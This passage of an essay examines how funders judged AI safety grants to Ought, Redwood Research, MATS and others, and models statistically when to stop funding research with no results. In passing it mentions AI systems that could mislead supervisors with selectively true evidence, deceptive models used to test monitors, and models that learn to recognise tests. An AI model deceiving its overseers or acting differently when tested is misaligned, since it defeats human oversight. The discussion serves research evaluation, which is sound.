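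Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Ought, of $525,000, in May 2018. *Ought — General Support (2018)* based the case for the grant partly on the views of Christiano, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's work. He was excited by Ought's plan and was making a grant to Ought himself, and Open Philanthropy wrote that "we trust his judgement". It also thought Stuhlmüller was ready to notice problems and adjust his plans.

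Open Philanthropy expected few academic papers from Ought and would treat any as a bonus. Daniel Dewey, the grant's investigator, planned to phone Stuhlmüller once a year and read whatever Ought had put online. He would lean strongly towards renewal if the research progress impressed the staff and their advisers, and he considered other measures of success less important. This condition was stricter than the ones for MIRI, because a successful workshop could not easily have met it.

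Ought's first experiments asked people to complete a task by dividing it up. In March 2019 it switched to having them evaluate other people's answers, partly because checking an answer can be easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new set-up, in which a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read the review gave different answers, and one of them was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question got two more competing answers, and another judge chose between them in the same way, until a judge could decide without asking more questions.

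These trees of questions grew very large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer. In October 2019 Ought acknowledged it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, even for reading a music review.

The last experiment was simpler. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, meaning that the expert was at least 90% sure which. The expert built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges then rated single steps of the argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought classed a claim as true only if every step passed. It collected 2,722 judgments on about 50 claims, and Ought (2020) reported these results:

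| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The fuller arguments seem to have helped, but a judge who called every claim false would have scored 51%. With so few claims, the gap between 55% and 69% is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Ought also chose the pass mark, and how much weight to give the most sceptical judges, after it had the data. Under three other settings, the accuracy of the fullest arguments was 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought called the method "brittle".

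In one of the mistakes, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The critic meant immature adults, and the review mentioned that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation could correct the impression left by the first ones. This is close to the problem Ought was trying to solve, since a dishonest system could mislead its supervisors with true but selective evidence.

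Open Philanthropy gave Ought another $1 million over two years in November 2019. Ought says the experiments ended at the close of that year. In January 2020, when Ought published these results, Open Philanthropy added $1,593,333. The two grants made up 83% of the $3.1 million it gave Ought in all. The committee that had set MIRI's grants chose the amount of the January grant, and *Ought — General Support (2020)* repeats the statement that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Open Philanthropy did not say publicly whether it found the research progress impressive.

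Ought had designed a clear test, run it on real people and published an unflattering result with its data, which was more than most alignment groups had done by then. The committee may have valued that, and may also have thought Ought's staff worth supporting whatever they did next. In February 2020 Ought thanked its donors for their "hits-based" approach and for recognising that it was an unusual mixture of research and product development (Ought 2020). Christiano backed his opinion with $900,000 of his own money in that round. But he and Open Philanthropy were the round's two largest donors, and Open Philanthropy had relied on his judgment, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looks.

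### From experiments to a company

Ought spent 2020 building Elicit, at first a tool for people forecasting such things as how a disease would spread or when a new technology would arrive. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) argues that automating this kind of reasoning would also be a way to test how to delegate thinking to machines safely. By August 2022 Elicit had become an assistant for reviewing scientific papers, and Ought had ten staff.

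Elicit's design still used factored cognition. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, for example, its developers could split the question into whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting and whether the researchers knew. They could keep splitting until a small model only had to decide whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo. They hoped a system built from such steps would be easier to check than one large model trained only on its final answers.

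In a public question session that month, staff at Ought explained why they had left what they called "pure alignment research". Choosing a suitable task for an experiment had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism, and when an experiment failed, they could not tell whether they had picked a poor task or the mechanism didn't work. Product users gave them quicker and clearer feedback. This is a good reason for researchers to change their methods, but it is awkward for a funder, because a failed experiment that doesn't count against the idea gives the funder no reason to stop paying for it.

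The staff also thought it would be harder to balance research and product as a for-profit company. About a year later, Ought's board sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company that seeks profit but also commits itself to a public purpose. Ought (2023) reported that most of its staff had moved there, that Elicit had raised $9 million, and that Ought had kept a stake. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years. The board members, Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Christiano, had no conflicting interest in the new company and had obtained an independent valuation.

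Elicit claimed more than 200,000 users a month. That is a real achievement, but Open Philanthropy can take credit for only part of it, because by July 2022 Ought had also received $5 million from the Future Fund, a charity backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. More importantly, Open Philanthropy funded Ought because factored cognition might help keep powerful AI under control, and the number of people who search for papers with Elicit doesn't show whether it will. One questioner in 2022 worried that a tool for speeding up research would also speed up the development of dangerous AI.

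General support makes a case like this hard to close. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy usually ended a course of action once it looked bad. Ought itself ended the approach it had been pursuing and began another, so Open Philanthropy had to judge Ought's people instead of its idea. Able people who admit that an idea isn't working are often worth supporting, and Open Philanthropy had praised Stuhlmüller for this flexibility in 2018. It had also expected Ought to move towards applications if the research pointed that way.

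The trouble is what this does to the count of failures. Suppose each idea has a 10% chance of working, and a funder supports one group through four ideas. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34,

or 34%. If the funder counts groups, about a third of its bets look like successes. If it counts ideas, a tenth do. It has paid for four attempts in either case, so the flattering figure is misleading unless somebody remembers to count the cost of all four.

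### Redwood Research

Redwood Research, founded in Berkeley in 2021, received far more money in far less time. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given it about $20 million in two grants, and other donors had given slightly over $1 million. About a third of the total went to running Constellation, a shared workspace for people in the field. The rest paid for Redwood's own research, much of it on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network.

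Critics published a detailed assessment that year and found Redwood's output disappointing for the money. They compared what they considered its best work with strong papers by academics and independent researchers. Two doctoral students wrote one of those papers, on finding what a language model knows without supervision. The critics also reported personal relationships between two of Redwood's leaders and an Open Philanthropy grantmaker.

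One defender objected that this comparison doesn't show the money was wasted. A funder with plenty of money and few grantmakers lacks the time to find better options, so Redwood might be expensive and still be a good use of funds that would otherwise have sat idle. Another participant answered that Redwood had also taken up a good deal of the grantmakers' time, and several people complained that promising academics had gone without funding. The critics seem to have the stronger argument. A grant that produces good research can still be a poor choice if the same staff could have found three cheaper groups of equal quality, and Redwood's grants were large enough to make that a reasonable question.

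The critics, who were not calling for Redwood to close, pointed out that many successful organisations had changed direction at a similar size. Redwood later did so too, turning to AI control, which is research on ways to prevent an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong, for example by monitoring it. Longterm Wiki's page *Redwood Research* lists a further $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy for 2023.

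Control has since become a well-known branch of AI safety, which counts in favour of funding the people at Redwood through a poor start. It is weaker support for the original $20 million, because Redwood first spent two expensive years on other work and might have reached control with half the money.

### People trained and money raised

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger listed AI safety among the organisation's biggest wins. He wrote that its global health grants had saved over 100,000 lives and its animal welfare grants had improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals. In AI, he said, the funder had "jumpstarted the field" from 2015, and its grantees had gone on to do field-defining work in alignment, control and governance. He gave no figure for how much safer AI had become, which would be hard to estimate.

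Berger's main example was MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MATS, of $250,000, in 2019, when it was a side project by some students connected with Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger disclosed that his wife had joined its staff in December.

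Judged by its own aims, this grant did extremely well. A tiny sum helped start an institution that supplies a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies, an outcome nobody reading the application in 2019 could have been confident of. Coefficient Giving also has a fair reason to care about this outcome, since alignment research needs people to do it.

The 80% figure still overstates what the programme adds. A course that rejects at least 93% of its applicants will mostly admit people who are already talented and determined to work in the field. If 60 of every 100 alumni would have found jobs in the field anyway, MATS is responsible for 20 of the 80. Its training could also have made those 60 more productive, but the employment figure doesn't measure that. It also doesn't measure whether the alumni are working on methods that will succeed, and Dewey's plan to measure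 the growth of the field had the same weakness.

Karnofsky had also focused on people in 2018. At the event where he spoke of closing down bad courses of action, his AI example of an exciting but lesser-known grant was a set of fellowships for outstanding young researchers, which he hoped would make AI safety look like a good career. Eight years later the numbers were much larger, but Berger's main example of success was still the supply of people.

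The other common measure is how much money a group later raises. Manifund, a platform where donors give selected people budgets for making grants, used this measure when raising money for its 2026 programme. In August 2023, four of these grantmakers gave a total of $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group. According to Manifund, Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Manifund treated the early grant as if it had bought shares, and calculated that they had grown 53-fold in value to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its whole programme had given away.

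Manifund argued that, because giving is hits-based, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of ...". This is sound if someone can measure the successes, but a grant from Coefficient Giving is another funder's opinion about what a group might achieve. A start-up's valuation is also an opinion, but a sale eventually tests it, and Resolution has no buyers. Manifund's return would still be 53-fold if Coefficient Giving's grant were an enormous mistake, and a larger mistaken grant would make the return higher.

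The amount a group raises is an especially weak measure of success in a field with so few large donors. Suppose one funder gives a group its first grant and a second funder supports it partly because the first one did. The second grant then looks like independent confirmation of the first, and the group can cite both when it approaches a third funder. All three funders might be right, but the amount raised mostly shows that they agree.

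Some of Manifund's other examples rest on better evidence. A $190,000 grant helped a doctoral student and an undergraduate build a set of 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. The question set became the standard test for researchers who try to remove such knowledge from AI models. Grants of $25,000 and $2,500 supported a researcher and a website whose tools for studying neural networks are now used at large AI companies. Scientists usually adopt a tool because they find it helpful, not to please a donor. Adoption is therefore a check that the grantmakers don't control, though it doesn't show whether the resulting research will make AI safe.

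Manifund asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its past grants from best to worst, and used the ranking to help choose most of its examples. It published six of the top eight as its hits, with a link to all its grants. Readers would have to go through the rest to work out the success rate.

### Attempts to count the hits

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, published within months of Karnofsky's essay, Wildeford (2016) tried to measure the approach's success rate. He found hits-based giving plausible but suspected that its famous success stories suffered from survivorship bias. If a funder couldn't identify the best projects, he thought, hits-based giving might amount to giving at random, and an average project might do less good than the best global poverty charity donors already knew about. Open Philanthropy's own results could take decades to appear, so he proposed studying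 foundations that had long practiced hits-based giving.

His first idea was to take the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, add up the good done by their largest hits, and divide it by their total spending. If the result was only about as good as giving cash to poor people, he would be "pretty convinced" by hits-based giving, since most foundations weren't trying to do the most good. He offered $1,500 to anyone who could answer the question.

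By March 2017 he had a volunteer and a more careful design. They would list the 20 largest funders of foreign aid, including government agencies, and score each from 1 to 5 on how hits-based it was. They would then take the five largest hits-based funders and the five largest others, and look at each one's ten largest grants. From each set of ten, they would pick two grants that seemed likely to have had the most impact and two that seemed average, for a total of 40. Wildeford and a colleague would rank the 40 grants without knowing who had funded them, then try to estimate the impact of each. They expected the work to take 70 hours and raised the payment to $2,000.

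The project ended that August because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the others' records usually began after 2000. For ten years, arguments about hits-based giving have relied largely on anecdotes, partly because the people who could supply the figures never published them.

The second design also had a flaw that better records would not have fixed. It covered only a foundation's ten largest grants, so it would have missed small early ones such as the grant to MATS. A count of hits has to include every grant, because a sample that deliberately included the most promising ones would have made it difficult to say how often grants fail.

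In 2021, Nuño Sempere reviewed grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to reduce catastrophic risks. Checking all the grants from a given period is a better method than starting from known successes. But his review covered only about two dozen grants, enough to show whether grantees did what they said they would but too few to measure how often rare successes occur.

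In July 2022 the same fund approved $100,000 for a small studio to develop and market a video game explaining the stop-button problem, which is that an AI pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. A critic later pointed out that there was little to show for the money. The application's main evaluator agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He added that this is the normal result of funding an early-stage project, and that money had been unusually plentiful in 2022.

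The discussion then turned to what would have counted as success. An earlier game, in which the player is an AI that turns the world into paperclips, had attracted over 450,000 players in 11 days. One participant admired it but knew of nobody who had taken up safety work because of it, and concluded that such games were probably a poor investment. The evaluator replied that he knew several people who had discovered the ideas through it, and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000. Both knew the field well and the game had been out for years, but they still disagreed about its value. A funder will therefore have great difficulty judging a theory of how to align AI systems that haven't been built.

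Participants suggested that funders label a grant as hits-based when they make it, so that nobody can apply the label later to excuse a failure, and that they pay an outsider to review old grants. For a fund that gives away $1 million a year, 2% of three years' grants would provide $60,000, which one participant thought would pay for a competent person to do a good review in four to six months. Both proposals are cheap, and labeling is free. They would have helped with Ought. In 2018 its funder could have written down that the hit it wanted was a reliable way to supervise AI, before anyone knew there would be a popular search tool to point to as a success instead.

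In 2022, Open Philanthropy published a study of how accurate its staff's forecasts about grants had been. Such a study can show whether an investigator is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen. This is useful, and few foundations try it. But the study covers only near-term events, such as a group hiring four people. An investigator could be perfectly calibrated about those and still overestimate the chance that the research will prevent a catastrophe by a factor of a hundred.

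### The dispute over independent evaluation

In 2026 people in the field debated whether AI safety grantees should have outside evaluators. A critic had described the monitoring of some programmes as weak, incomplete and prone to bias, and thought donors should be surer of what tens of millions of dollars were adding. A defender of the existing arrangements preferred that the organisations analyse their own work.

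An adviser to wealthy donors, who also manages a global health fund, found this astonishing. He complained that AI safety grantees often claimed their field was unique and exempt from the usual rules. He wrote that almost everybody accepts that independent analysis is better than in-house analysis. He also denied that a grant from Coefficient Giving was a sufficient check. Its staff try to choose the best grants available, which is different from measuring afterwards what an organisation changed. He noted that GiveWell relies on specialists to measure the effects of the programmes it supports. He thought that belief in short timelines had led to a lot of grantmaking on trust, because people reasoned that with so much at stake they should just spend money on their best bets.

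The defender reasonably objected that a small organisation with five funders could spend a good part of its year filling in different forms. The adviser answered that funders should agree on the same few indicators. He had worked on the charity side and believed a grantee could report on a sensible plan in less than half a day. In one example, the grantee would report only which of three tests it had passed.

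Choosing the indicators is harder. One proposal for programmes that place people in government was to count how many were still in the target institutions after 24 months. The adviser thought this standard was too easy to meet, because a person can hold a job for two years without influencing anything. He recalled an organisation proudly reporting that someone it had placed had written a memo on AI safety for the National Security Council. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite of what it recommended.

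An independent evaluator would have caught that, and would probably also have asked how many MATS alumni would be in the field without MATS. This is a good reason to hire one. But the adviser's experience came from global health, where an evaluator can count illnesses before and after a programme. An evaluator of early alignment research would have been free of the grantee's and the funder's biases, but would have had no comparable measure. They would have had to consult much the same small group of experts as the funder did, and the 2016 review of MIRI suggests that this might settle little.

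### Technical grants after 2024

According to Coefficient Giving, its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Early in 2025, staff saw that better AI was making empirical safety work more tractable. The main obstacle had shifted from a shortage of useful research approaches to a shortage of money and people. Staff published a detailed list of the research they wanted, invited proposals and shortened the approval process.

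If this is correct, results should also have become easier to judge, and the funder needs the 2016 rationale less. Karnofsky had to defend grants for research on systems that nobody had built. A team that now claims its monitoring method can catch a deceptive model can test it on a model that researchers have trained to deceive, and report within a year how often it worked. Investigators can compare two such teams and decline to renew the grant of the one whose method keeps failing. A group that publishes nothing useful for two years can no longer blame a lack of systems to experiment on.

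Part of the old uncertainty remains, because a method that works on present models might fail on more capable ones that have learned to recognise a test. The funder is still betting on that step, and the 2016 argument still applies to it. But a grantee now has to show that its method works on existing systems before the funder needs to take a chance on future ones. MIRI and Ought were never in a position to provide that evidence.

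The change could also hurt the kind of work that hits-based giving was meant to protect. When a funder can choose among hundreds of proposals with measurable results, a theorist with a strange idea and nothing to demonstrate will look worse, even if her idea is as promising as it would have been in 2016. Berger expected growth to bring "a natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution, and he wanted the organisation to keep making occasional bets that seemed weird.

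Funders also lose more money when they are wrong about a larger grant. If Manifund's account of the Resolution grant is accurate, Coefficient Giving committed slightly more to that one organisation than it gave to technical safety in all of 2025. A portfolio of two hundred grants can be good even if 180 of them fail, but a single grant of the same total size has to work, or someone has to notice in time that it isn't working.

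## What years without results should tell a funder

How soon a funder can tell that a project is failing depends on how soon it would have shown results if it were going well. Five years without a win is a bad sign for a housing campaign, but it is little evidence against a research group whose ideas would take fifty years to produce results even if they were right. A simple model can estimate when failure would become noticeable in each case.

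### Silence as evidence

Suppose a line of research is sound with probability p. If it is sound, it produces visible results at random, at an average rate of λ a year, called the signal rate. If it is unsound, it never produces any. A visible result is one that well-informed outsiders would recognise as progress. In the examples that follow, fast research has a signal rate of 0.2, or one result every five years on average, and slow research has a rate of 0.02, or one every fifty years.

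Sound research stays silent for t years with probability e^(−λt), and unsound research always stays silent. After t silent years, the probability that the research is sound is therefore

p·e^(−λt) ÷ (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

If ten of 100 groups are sound and their research is fast, about 4.5 of the ten will still have no results after four years, as will all 90 unsound groups. A group without results then has a 4.5 in 94.5 chance of being sound, or 4.8%. If the research is slow, 9.2 of the ten sound groups will still have no results, and the chance is 9.3%, close to the original 10%. An investigator deciding on a renewal therefore learns much more from four years without results when the group's research is fast.

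### When a grant falls below the bar

Suppose a grant to a sound group does $120 of good per dollar, a grant to an unsound group does none, and the funding bar is $4. A grant to a group with a 10% chance of being sound has an expected value of $12 per dollar, three times the bar. It falls below the bar when that chance drops under 4 ÷ 120, or about 3.3%.

The date is easiest to find with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each silent year multiplies the odds by e^(−λ). The odds start at 10 to 90, or 0.111, and reach the bar at 0.0345, so the grant should end after

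ln(0.111 ÷ 0.0345) ÷ λ = 1.17 ÷ λ years.

That is about 6 years for fast research and 58 for slow research. These times change if the grant starts further above the bar or closer to it. In each row below, the chance of soundness starts at 10%, and only the value of success changes.

| Value at the start, as a multiple of the bar | Silent years before a fast grant should end | Silent years before a slow grant should end |
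|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 22 |
| 3 | 6 | 58 |
| 10 | 12 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 351 |

Higher stakes justify a longer wait for results, but the wait grows slowly. For fast research, raising the value of success from ten times the bar to a thousand times adds only 23 years. So even a funder that believes it is preventing a global catastrophe has a date by which it should stop, provided the research is of a kind that would show results fairly often. The first row shows that if selection has made the investigator's estimate twice as high as it should be, a fast grant that seems to justify a six-year wait justifies only two years.

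A funder who stops on these dates will drop some sound groups. If a grant starts at three times the bar, that will be the 31% of sound groups that still have no results by the stopping date, whether the research is fast or slow.

A funder can also calculate how often sound research would have to produce visible results for a deadline to be informative. Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment of MIRI after two years. Suppose the research had a 10% chance of being sound, three times what the funding bar required. Two years without a visible result would have been enough to end the grant only if sound research of that kind produced one about every 20 months. If it produced one about every five years, the chance would have fallen only to 6.9%, still twice what the bar required.

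### Waiting in order to learn

These dates are too early in one respect. They come from comparing the good a grant does now with what the money could do elsewhere, but a grant also buys information. If a breakthrough comes next year, the funder will know that the research is sound and can keep funding it at a return of thirty times the bar. Economists call the value of keeping this chance open "option value."

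*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) works out how much longer it is worth waiting. In its model, a player divides her time between two slot machines, or "bandits". One is safe and has a known payoff, s. The other is risky and either never pays or pays g on average, in lumps that arrive at random. The paper's examples are a health authority trying a new drug and an oil company exploring a new site. An earlier version (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) also mentions academics who pursue a common research agenda.

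As long as the risky machine pays nothing, the player's confidence in it falls by the formula above. A player who thought only about the present would give up when her confidence reached s ÷ g. A player who values information should continue until it reaches a lower cut-off,

p* = μs ÷ ((μ + 1)g − s), with μ = r ÷ λ,

where r is the yearly discount rate, which measures how much less a benefit is worth for each year it is delayed. Keller and colleagues write the denominator differently, as (μ + 1)(g − s) + μs, but the two expressions are equal.

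For the grant that starts at three times the bar, g is 30 times s. With a discount rate of 3%, the results are:

| | Fast research | Slow research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of soundness at which to stop | 0.45% | 2.0% |
| Silent years before stopping, without option value | 6 | 58 |
| Silent years before stopping, with option value | 16 | 84 |
| Share of sound groups dropped, without option value | 31% | 31% |
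| Share of sound groups dropped, with option value | 4% | 19% |

Continuing can be justified even with a 0.45% chance. Suppose the group costs $1 million a year. In its sixteenth year without results, it does about $0.5 million of good in expectation, while the same money would do $4 million of good elsewhere, so the funder gives up roughly $3.5 million by continuing. The chance of a breakthrough that year is 0.2 × 0.45%, or about one in 1,100. A breakthrough would add $116 million of good every year from then on, which is worth $3.9 billion at a 3% discount rate. A one in 1,100 chance of that is also worth about $3.5 million, so this is the year in which continuing stops being worthwhile.

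The option is worth less relative to the wait when research is slow, because a year of funding is unlikely to bring news. *Bandit problems with Levy processes* (2014) proves, for a much wider class of problems, that the player should give up at a higher level of confidence when signals are less informative or when she discounts the future more. A funder should still give up on slow research later, because confidence in it falls slowly.

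Hits-based funders could use this result to defend waiting a long time for progress, but it assumes that the extra benefit of a breakthrough continues every year from then on. After a real breakthrough in alignment, other donors, governments and AI companies would probably want to pay for more, and the original funder's money would soon matter less. If the extra benefit lasted only ten years, the limits would fall from 16 and 84 years to 11 and 66. On the other hand, a funder that could multiply its spending after a breakthrough would have reason to wait longer. Sixteen years therefore looks like a generous limit for fast research, and the model can't support an estimate much more precise than six to sixteen years.

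### Effort counts, not years

Keller and colleagues show that, without a breakthrough, the player's confidence depends on the total effort put into the risky machine and not on how quickly she puts it in. For a funder, this means counting group-years. If three groups of similar size pursue the same agenda and none has results after two years, that is six group-years without results, enough to lower a fast grant from three times the bar to the bar itself. Three investigators who each judged one grant alone would see only two years without results, and all three would renew.

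If a group spends half its general support on the agenda and half on workshops, twelve years without results count against the agenda only as much as six years would if all the money went to the agenda. General support lets a grantee divide its time like this without telling anyone, so the investigator has to find out how much research the money paid for before treating a lack of results as evidence against the agenda.

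*The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) studies a harder case, in which the researcher controls the money and may spend it on something else. Bergemann and Hege say that research foundations face this problem when they decide on renewals. If no research happened, nobody has learned anything, so the project looks as promising as before and the researcher can ask for another round. They also note that researchers who get bad news may keep it from their backers because they are overconfident or want the search to go on.

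One economic model of research funding compares an investor who watches the work closely, and always knows whether the money went into research, with one who keeps a distance and can't tell. The distant investor does better because its growing pessimism commits it to a finite end date, so the entrepreneur knows that stalling won't earn extra years. The close investor can always be talked into another round. Funders of early alignment research were close to their grantees in the same way.

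But the model only partly fits alignment research. In the model, success ends the funding, which gives the entrepreneur a reason to stall. A successful alignment group would be offered more money than it could spend, so few of its researchers would want to hide a breakthrough, though they might well hide, or fail to see, that they haven't made one. Bergemann and Hege also find that funding stops earlier than is ideal, largely because the investor has to leave the entrepreneur enough of the profit to make honest work worthwhile. A philanthropist takes no profit, so that result gives alignment funders little reason to wait longer.

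### Paying in stages

A funder facing uncertainty can pay for a project in stages. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, analysed projects with several stages, where the funder can stop after any stage but benefits only if it pays for all of them. Their example of a good early stage is a seismic test before drilling for oil. Even if the well is expected to lose money before the test, the cheap test can be worth buying, because the company will drill only if the result is encouraging.

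One rule for deciding whether to continue a project weighs the cost of finishing it against the expected benefit and how uncertain that benefit is. If finishing would cost $1 million and the standard deviation of the benefit is $0.5 million, the funder should continue as long as the expected benefit is at least $0.79 million. If the standard deviation is $1.25 million, the funder should continue even if the expected benefit is zero. More uncertainty makes continuing more attractive because the funder can stop if early results are bad and still gain the full benefit if they are good.

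This would justify funding speculative research if each stage gave the funder new information. Roberts and Weitzman assume that uncertainty shrinks steadily as money is spent, so that a project with half its costs still to come is half as uncertain as it was at the start. They set aside research that advances by sudden breakthroughs, which they suggest calling the "Eureka" case. A group working on the theory of machines that nobody has built is much closer to that case. After two years of funding, its backers may be as uncertain as they were at the beginning. If so, dividing ten years of support into five two-year grants gives the funder five chances to stop but no better basis for deciding whether to.

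Funding research in stages does help if the first stage can be an informative test, meaning one that the proposed method could fail. A group with a method for supervising powerful AI, for example, might spend its first $200,000 testing the method on people, as Ought did, before anyone pays for the theory.

### How much a review should count

Funders of alignment research have mostly relied on expert opinion instead of waiting for results, and the same reasoning applies to expert opinion as to a lack of results. A review is evidence only to the extent that the reviewer reacts differently to sound and unsound work, and MIRI had predicted that its reviewers would react the same way to both.

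Suppose a reviewer is favourable 30% of the time when the work is sound and 5% of the time when it isn't. If a funder asks one reviewer and gets a favourable answer, it should multiply the odds by 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6, which raises a 10% chance of soundness to 40%. An unfavourable answer multiplies the odds by 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 0.74, which lowers the chance to 7.6%. Now suppose the funder asks eight reviewers and exactly one is favourable. The odds change by

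6 × (0.70 ÷ 0.95)⁷ = 0.71,

so the chance falls to 7.3%. The same favourable review that quadrupled the chance when it stood alone can't make up for seven unfavourable ones.

| Favourable reviews out of eight | Odds multiplied by | Chance of soundness, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 1% |
| One | 0.71 | 7% |
| Two | 5.8 | 39% |
| Three | 47 | 84% |

The number of reviewers the funder asks therefore matters. If it asks eight about an unsound project, the chance that at least one will like it is 34%. A funder that keeps asking until it finds an enthusiastic reviewer, and then ignores the others, will overrate most of the projects it supports.

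All of this assumes that the reviews are independent, meaning that once we know whether the work is sound, we can learn nothing more about one reviewer's verdict from another's. Reviewers trained in the same field often share its blind spots. If all eight would dismiss an unfamiliar approach for the same reason, eight unfavourable reviews provide no more evidence than one, and the chance that the work is sound is 7.6% instead of 1%. Open Philanthropy's reviewers at least wrote their assessments of MIRI's papers before the funder's staff and advisers met for a day to discuss them, so the discussion could not influence the reviews.

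The usual reply is that some reviewers are better judges than others. Open Philanthropy could say that the researcher whose praise led to the large 2017 grant was much better placed to judge than the rest. Suppose such a reviewer praises 60% of sound work and 3% of unsound work. Their praise multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 20, and even after seven ordinary unfavourable reviews the chance that it is sound is 21%, twice what it was at the start. This is a good reply if the funder had reason to trust the reviewer before hearing the verdict, as Open Philanthropy did because of the researcher's reputation and interest in AI safety.

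But the reviewer's interest in AI safety could make their praise stronger evidence, if they understand the problem better, or weaker evidence, if they are more inclined to like any serious attempt to solve it. If they would praise unsound work 20% of the time, their praise only triples the odds that the work is sound, and with the same seven unfavourable reviews the chance that it is sound falls to under 4%.

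Counting the 2017 review as one vote against the outside reviewers of 2016 would also be unfair, because none of them had seen logical induction, which MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. Their reviews were evidence about the same agenda and institute, which is weaker than evidence about the same result.

Even if MIRI's prediction is true, a favourable review can still be strong evidence. Suppose experts are so hard to impress that they praise sound work of this kind only 10% of the time, and unsound work 1% of the time. An unfavourable review then multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 0.91, so a funder can almost ignore it, while a favourable one multiplies them by ten. A funder that believes this has a reason to raise its support after one enthusiastic review, but it can no longer use bad reviews as a reason to stop.

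A funder can weigh reviews against years without results. A favourable review that multiplies the odds by six offsets nine years without results from fast research, or 90 years from slow research. An ordinary unfavourable review counts as much as a year and a half without results from fast research. Once a slow project gets one good review, its funder may gain nothing by waiting, because no plausible number of years without results would outweigh that review.

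### Stating the signal rate beforehand

A funder can't set any of these dates without first estimating the signal rate, which is how often sound work of a given kind would show results. In the sixth year without results, a group that should lose its grant looks the same as one that should keep it for 58 years. The funder should treat them differently only because it expected from the start that sound work of the second group's kind would show results less often.

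Suppose an investigator doesn't know how quickly sound research would produce results, and thinks fast and slow are equally likely. After six years without results, she should think it 75% likely that the research, if sound, is slow, because fast research would probably have produced something by then. After 24 years, she should be almost certain of this. Each year without results makes her less confident in the group, but it also makes a lack of results look more normal, so a grant that starts at three times the funding bar stays above it for 24 years instead of six. Her reasoning is valid, but an investigator who starts with no estimate can use the same argument after the fact, and decide in year six that the research was always going to take decades.

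Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts about its decisions in early 2016, a few months before its first MIRI grant, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), a study of those forecasts, describes an optional section of the internal case for a grant where the investigator can state an event, a date and a probability.

In one of Prieto's examples, which is close to what a stopping rule needs, an investigator gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Suppose the same forecast were made for an alignment group with a 10% chance of being sound. Even if the expert would praise sound work 90% of the time, an overall figure of 75% means that they would also praise unsound work 73% of the time. Praise would then be almost no reason to continue, because it would raise the chance of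 soundness only from 10% to 12%, but a lack of praise would be quite a good reason to stop, because it would lower the chance to 4%. To see this, the investigator has to write down separate forecasts for sound and unsound work, and the form requires only one.

A funder should expect few visible results. If a group's approach has a 10% chance of being sound, the chance that the group shows a result within four years is 5.5% if sound research produces results quickly and 0.8% if it produces them slowly. A funder couldn't tell which forecast was right from one group without results, but it could from fifty, if they were independent. All fifty would have no results 6% of the time if sound research was fast and 68% of the time if it was slow. So a large funder could use its whole portfolio to learn how quickly sound research in a field produces results.

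But small probabilities are hard to estimate. By March 2022 Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 as true or false. Most were reasonably well calibrated, but events that staff gave a 10% chance or less, 6% on average, happened 12% of the time. Events they thought at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. Overall, the predictions were only somewhat more accurate than giving every event a 50% chance. Prieto adds that investigators usually scored their own predictions and made most of them in seconds or minutes. Getting a signal rate wrong by a factor of two doubles or halves the time until the stopping date, so given this record, any such date is probably rough.

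Only 13% of the predictions were for four or more years ahead, and slow research needs much longer forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to draw many, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge. A claim that sound work would show a result once in fifty years is precise enough, but whoever makes it will have left the job before anyone can check it. Such a forecast could justify a grant without the forecaster ever being held accountable, so a funder ought to ask for much better reasons for a slow rate of results than for a fast one.

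### Partial results, new agendas and a deadline

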